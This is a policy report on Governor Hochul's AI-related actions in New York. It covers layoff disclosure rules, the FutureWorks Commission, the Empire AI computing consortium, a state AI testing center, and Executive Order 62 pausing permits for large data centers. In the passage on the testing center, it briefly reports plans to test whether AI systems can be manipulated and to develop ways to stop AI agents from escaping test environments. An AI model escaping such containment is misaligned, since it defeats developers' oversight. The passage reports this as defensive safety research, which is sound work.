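The LOADinG Act does not apply to private employers, but Hochul has asked them to report when automation contributes to a mass layoff. New York's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act generally requires 90 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. A mass layoff affects at least 250 full-time employees within 30 days, or at least 25 if they make up a third of the workforce at the site (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*).

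In her January 2025 State of the State address, Hochul proposed that employers disclose layoffs tied to automation. That March, the Labor Department added a checkbox to its layoff notice form for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick it must name the technology. New York was the first state to request this information, according to Bloomberg Tax's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025).

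None of the more than 160 companies that filed notices in a little over a year attributed layoffs to AI or automation, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) repeated this finding in December, but only for the first year. No newer count seems to be available.

The true number is unlikely to be zero. Giella reports a count by the consulting firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas in which employers nationwide cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total. Some of those employers may have blamed AI because it looked better than admitting to poor sales. In a Gallup poll published in June, only 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason they lost their jobs. Still, if even a small part of the national figure is right, some New York employers probably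 should have ticked the box.

The form gives employers little reason to check the automation box. The state did not amend the WARN Act, and National Law Review notes that employers may wonder whether they have to answer, what "automation" includes, and whether AI must be the only cause. Gutstein and Uddin, however, describe the checkbox as mandatory. California wrote its own requirement into law in September 2026, effective July 2027.

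A better form would still miss small layoffs. In July 2026, the New York State Nurses Association said Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx had laid off 12 nurses as a direct result of AI, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). A layoff of 12 people is normally too small to require a notice.

The Legislature passed a much broader reporting requirement in June 2026. The AI Labor Information Act, sponsored by Senator Michelle Hinchey and Assemblymember Harry Bronson, would apply to publicly traded companies and to businesses with more than 50 employees. Each year they would have to estimate how many workers AI had displaced, how many it had led them to hire, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it. A company that failed to report could owe up to $500 a day, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's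 First System* (2026).

Critics doubt that companies can answer such questions. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group, told National Law Review that most AI tools make workers more productive rather than replace them directly, so it is unclear when AI has "contributed" to a job cut. He would rather the state paid for retraining. In August, Hinchey and several unions urged Hochul to sign the bill, arguing that the state needs regular data to decide where to invest in training, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Hochul has until the end of the year and does not appear to have acted on the bill by early December. If she signs it as passed, the first reports will be due on March 1, 2027.

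### Public training and the FutureWorks Commission

On March 19, 2026, Hochul told business leaders at a breakfast in New York City that she was creating the FutureWorks Commission to advise her on AI and jobs. Two training programs from Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, accompanied the announcement. One is to train low-income New Yorkers in AI and connect them with internships and jobs at technology companies. The other is to train entrepreneurs and small businesses through the state's Entrepreneurship Assistance Centers, according to Particle.news' *New York Launches FutureWorks Commission to Guide AI’s Workforce Impact*. The industry group Tech:NYC (2026) welcomed the spending on training and small businesses. There seem to be no public figures on how many people either program has trained.

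Commissions in Albany often miss their deadlines. City & State's *Hochul, DiNapoli want more information on AI’s threat and benefits* reported that a health care commission Hochul set up in 2023 had still not released its report, though its recommendations were due by the end of 2024. Hochul said FutureWorks would be different and produce "real, tangible recommendations" that she could carry out by executive order, agency policy or the budget.

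The commission has 20 members from technology, education, labor and economic development. Its chairs are Tom Perez, a former US labor secretary; Thasunda Brown Duckett, the chief executive of the retirement company TIAA; and Molly Kinder, who studied AI and work at the Brookings Institution. Another member, Alexander Colvin, dean of Cornell's labor relations school, expects jobs to shift rather than disappear, as they did when workers moved from farms to factories during the industrial revolution (*Cornell labor expert tapped for New York commission on AI*).

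Hochul has also held listening sessions to inform the commission's work, according to Allwork.Space. At one on August 19, she met with women in office jobs. *State warns AI poses threat to office jobs mostly held by women* (LaMantia, 2026) reported that women hold about 84% of the state's administrative jobs and that the Labor Department expects openings in office and administrative work to decline by 0.6% a year through 2034. Kinder said at the session that these jobs might disappear one or two at a time in an office, unlike jobs lost when a factory closes. If Kinder is right, most of the losses will never appear in a layoff notice, though the vacancy figures in Hinchey's bill might reveal some of them.

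Lynn Brooks, a board member of an office workers' union, urged Hochul to pass legislation on AI in the workplace and to make employers negotiate with unions over it, according to OPEIU Local 153's *Local 153 Executive Board Member Lynn Brooks Meets with Governor Kathy Hochul*. Hochul, by contrast, emphasized training when she spoke to LaMantia, saying her proposals would help people learn to use AI in their current jobs or prepare for work that AI is less likely to replace, such as health care. The nurses' complaint against Montefiore a month earlier suggests that some health care jobs may also be at risk.

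Hochul met with the commission at the end of September, while it was still preparing its recommendations (Browne (2026), in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*). The recommendations are due by the end of 2026, in time for her January State of the State, and the commission does not appear to have published any by early December.

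## Investment in AI and limits on data centers

While the FutureWorks Commission studies how AI may affect jobs, Hochul has been trying to attract AI research to New York by putting public money into a supercomputer for universities and a center that will test advanced AI systems. Since July 2026, she has also held up state permits for the largest new data centers, which house the servers companies use to train and run AI models.

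### Empire AI

In January 2024, Hochul proposed Empire AI, a consortium whose members would pool their money and share one computing center. Few universities can afford the specialized chips needed to train a large AI model, and she argued that researchers, public interest organizations and small companies were "being left behind", as Caribbean Life's *Hochul seeks to make NY a global leader in artificial intelligence* reported.

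The original plan combined $275 million from the state with $25 million each from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, according to StateScoop's *New York governor Hochul proposes AI research center*. Those contributions total $375 million. The Legislature approved the state's share in the 2024 budget, and the University at Buffalo became the site, the business journal CNYBJ reported. The project has since grown, and Hell Gate's *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026) put it at $500 million in November. The private backers include the Simons Foundation and Tom Secunda, who co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg and chairs the consortium's board.

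The four universities founded the consortium with SUNY, the City University of New York and the Flatiron Institute, a research center in Manhattan. The University of Rochester, the Rochester Institute of Technology and the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai joined later. None of the ten members is a company, but Hochul expected small firms to benefit indirectly, as universities used the computing center to help start new ones.

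SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) reports that researchers have used Empire AI to model biological and chemical interactions, look for new ways to detect and treat disease, and study how hate speech spreads online. The description from SUNY, a consortium member, does not include the number of projects or any published results, so it is hard to judge what the state has gained for its money so far.

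In her 2026 State of the State, Hochul proposed Empire AI Beta, an upgrade with 11 times the computing power of the earlier system. SUNY expected it to be the most advanced academic supercomputer in the world. In November, Hochul described Empire AI as "the highest computing power anywhere outside the private sector". This claim is doubtful, because the federal government's national laboratories run very large supercomputers, such as El Capitan in California.

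Hochul has also sought advice from the technology industry through her Emerging Technology Advisory Board, which she set up to help make New York a center for new technology. Its co-chairs are Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, and Tarika Barrett, the chief executive of the nonprofit Girls Who Code. The board made its recommendations in December 2024. The Legislature had funded Empire AI eight months earlier, so the board's recommendations did not lead to it.

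### The center for testing AI systems

On January 21, 2026, Hochul announced a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at SUNY's Binghamton University. Donors led by Secunda, who studied there, gave $30 million, and SUNY committed another $25 million in capital funding. On November 10, Hochul presented the project again as the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research. According to *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026), its staff will test the most advanced AI systems, do scientific research and train safety specialists.

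CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reported that the tests will examine whether people can manipulate a system and whether it can produce dangerous results or compromise privacy. Greg Morrisett, one of the center's interim directors, also wants to develop ways to keep AI agents from escaping the closed environments where developers test them.

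The center's researchers will also help carry out the RAISE Act. From January 1, 2027, large developers must give the state detailed documents on how they manage safety, and the center will help assess them, according to Hell Gate. DIGIT, the office that administers the act, announced its first full-time employee only in September, so it probably needs the help. But a company's description of its safeguards is much less useful for assessing safety than the model itself, and it is unclear how the center would get access to unreleased models.

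The center is due to start work by the new year. In January, SUNY promised an immediate national search for the center's leaders, but ten months later Hochul named interim directors from two other universities. Morrisett is the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing is Columbia's executive vice president for research.

The money may also be tight. Hell Gate reported that the center would employ about 80 scientists. If each cost $200,000 a year, the $30 million gift would cover their pay for less than two years. Capital funding normally goes to buildings and equipment. News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026) described the center as "bringing together" about 80 scientists and researchers. These could include professors whose universities already pay them, in which case the gift would last much longer but fewer people would work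 on testing full time.

### What Executive Order 62 pauses

Hochul signed Executive Order 62 in Brooklyn on July 14, 2026, making New York the first state to pause large data centers. *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026) quotes her as saying, "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill."

The order covers data centers that use, or could use, 50 megawatts of electricity or more, enough for tens of thousands of homes. The state Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) must pause its processing of discretionary permits to build or expand them. A permit is discretionary if DEC decides whether the project is acceptable instead of only checking that the paperwork is in order. These can include permits for wetlands, air pollution, water use and stormwater, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting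 Pause* (2026).

Applications that the department declared complete before July 14 can go ahead. Those still incomplete on that date, and all new ones, must wait. The department may also require any applicant to state in writing whether a project involves a data center, which makes it harder for a developer to avoid the pause by describing the building as something else. *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (Kosek and Lee, 2026) highlights this clause and notes that the order does not cover permit renewals for projects already under construction.

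The order does not cover local approvals, so a town can still grant zoning changes and building permits. A developer that needs no discretionary state permit can start construction.

The order exempts data centers used mainly for research, including quantum computing and biomedical work. It also exempts those used mainly for university research or medical care, and specifically names the activities of Empire AI, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review*. The law firm Foley & Lardner also lists manufacturing as exempt. The order therefore mainly restricts the commercial centers that cloud and AI companies use.

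The pause ends when the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, submits a final "generic environmental impact statement" and its findings. The statement, which examines a type of development rather than one project, must cover electricity, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. The public can comment on it.

Hochul said the pause would last "up to one year", but the order sets no fixed end date, as Greenberg Traurig and Foley & Lardner both note. Kosek and Lee give a 12-month deadline for the statement in one paragraph but call the one-year figure a target in the next. If the review runs late, the pause will apparently continue until the department finishes or Hochul changes the order.

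DataBank, a data center company, plans a 15-megawatt expansion in Orangetown, north of New York City. The addition is well below the 50-megawatt threshold, so the order should not delay it. But the threshold applies to the whole data center, so a company that added 15 megawatts to a site already using 35 would reach it. A developer could also avoid the pause by keeping a new project at 49 megawatts.

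### Who will pay for the grid

The order also started work on longer-term rules, mostly about costs. When a large customer connects to the grid, the utility may have to build new lines and substations, and other customers can pay part of the cost. The order's stated policy is that everyday New Yorkers should not pay those costs.

As of May 2026, data centers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of demand to the state's grid, and more than 8 of those had entered the queue in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). The queue is about 18 times the 657-megawatt capacity of data centers in the whole New York-New Jersey market at the end of 2025, although developers often request connections for projects they never build.

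The order directs the Department of Public Service to consider a Grid Acceleration Fund that data centers would pay into. The fund could help pay for grid improvements and might protect other customers if a developer cancels a project after a utility has started building for it. The department may also look at requiring data centers to pay for their own clean power or batteries. By February 12, 2027, its staff must publish a proposal on connecting large users to the grid, under a proceeding that was already open when Hochul signed the order. The Department of Environmental Conservation has a year to report on whether its rules on water use need to change.

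Host communities may get money too. The order gave Empire State Development 60 days to write guidance for local governments negotiating with developers. In its outline, the agency suggested a contribution of $1 million per megawatt, or $50 million for the smallest data center the order covers. Towns could spend it on needs such as housing, infrastructure and public services. Because the figure is only a suggestion, a town that badly wants the project might settle for less.

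Cole Jermyn, a lawyer at the Environmental Defense Fund, said in Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* that the order's effect will depend on this work. He said executive orders are not usually the place for detailed utility policy.

### The Legislature's broader bill

On June 4, 2026, almost six weeks before the order, the Legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, sponsored in the Senate by Kristen Gonzalez. It would pause permits for smaller data centers as well and impose requirements that continue after the pause ends.

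| | Executive Order 62 | Responsible Data Center Development Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 50 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| Permits paused | Discretionary DEC permits | All DEC permits and approvals |
| Projects spared | Applications complete before July 14, 2026; research, medical and some other uses | Projects under construction when the act takes effect; changes to existing permits and renewals |
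| End of the pause | When the state finishes its environmental review | One year after the act takes effect |
| Lasting rules | Agencies study the options and may propose rules | New electricity and water rate classes, labor and efficiency standards, benefits for host communities |

Some of the lasting rules would also apply to existing data centers, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). The order does not cover an expansion like DataBank's, but the bill might, because adding 15 megawatts to a site that already uses 5 would bring it to the 20-megawatt threshold.

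Hochul's office called the bill complicated, and one of her staff said an order was the fastest way to act while she negotiated with lawmakers. Foley & Lardner reported that some lawyers compared this to 2024, when she used her executive power, rather than signing or vetoing a bill, to change New York City's congestion pricing program, which the Legislature had approved.

As of December 2, Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the data center bill. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, reported that the bill was still on its way to her desk and that Gonzalez had spoken at a rally that day. In an October op-ed, *New York still needs more AI regulation* (2026), Gonzalez had also pressed Hochul to act.

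The law firm Hodgson Russ expects a veto by the end of the year, since the order already gives Hochul a pause on terms she chose. Lawmakers would have very little time to override a late veto because the Legislature's current term ends with the year. Hochul could instead sign the bill in return for a chapter amendment that raises the threshold or drops some of the lasting rules, as she did with the RAISE Act. If she signed the bill unchanged in December 2026, its pause would run until December 2027, about five months after the order's promised year ends.

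### Supporters and opponents of the pause

The main argument for a pause concerns electricity bills. Liz Moran of the environmental law group Earthjustice said that one in four New Yorkers already cannot afford theirs, according to Earthjustice's *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium*. Kate Boicourt of the Environmental Defense Fund told Inside Climate News that the state needs common standards because, if each town writes its own rules, a project that one town prohibits may move to the next.

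Many supporters consider the order too weak. Eric Wood of the New York Public Interest Research Group placed it halfway between the positions of the technology industry and Hochul's constituents, and preferred the Legislature's bill. Food & Water Watch, which opposes data centers on environmental grounds, originally proposed a three-year pause.

Opponents of the moratorium include Mark McManus, president of the United Association, the plumbers and pipefitters union, who said it "kills good-paying union jobs". His members build data centers, so they could soon lose work because of the pause. The jobs argument is weaker for towns that host data centers, because running one takes far fewer people than building it.

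Greenberg Traurig, a law firm that represents developers, warned that the order could discourage data center development in New York and drive it to other states. Cuddy & Feder, which also advises developers, objected similarly to the Legislature's bill, saying it would create "several significant headwinds". The firm also stressed the economic and national security benefits of data centers.

Investors have alternatives to New York. Virginia had 11,275 megawatts of data centers in operation at the end of 2025, about 17 times as much as New York and New Jersey combined. The order can therefore do little to slow the national growth of AI, but it could matter more as an example to other states. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution called New York a "trendsetter state" and expected others to follow. Maine's legislature had approved a moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

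The pause also had little political risk. In a Gallup poll published in May, nearly three-quarters of Americans, including more than 60% of Republicans, opposed data centers in their own area. The poll was national and did not cover a state moratorium, so it is only indirect evidence of what New Yorkers thought of the order. Hochul signed the order less than four months before the election and promoted it as setting the strongest standards for data centers. She defeated Blakeman easily in November (Lewis, 2026, *Here's where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul*), but there is little evidence of how much data centers contributed to her victory.

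### Whether Hochul's position has changed

Hochul has consistently supported research computing. She has promoted Empire AI since January 2024, partly because private companies controlled so much computing power, and she protected it from her pause. The order might still look like a sudden turn against the industry, because the industry group Tech:NYC had praised her record on technology four months earlier, in March 2026, as she announced the FutureWorks Commission.

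Hochul's position on commercial data centers changed. Before her order, she had said that municipalities should decide whether to allow them, according to Inside Climate News. When the Legislature passed its bill in June, she told reporters that "the status quo can't continue" and that the state needed to get more benefits from the centers it hosts, Newsday reported. By July she had ordered the state to hold up permits. The bill and the coming election probably both pushed her to act, although the order doesn't affect local decisions and is much narrower than what lawmakers wanted.

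Since then, she has not consistently opposed the industry. On November 20 she vetoed a bill that would have made generative AI companies warn users that answers may be inaccurate, after trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that she said the bill was too broad and might violate free-speech protections. The trade groups had raised the same constitutional objection. Four days later she signed the moratorium on toys with chatbots.
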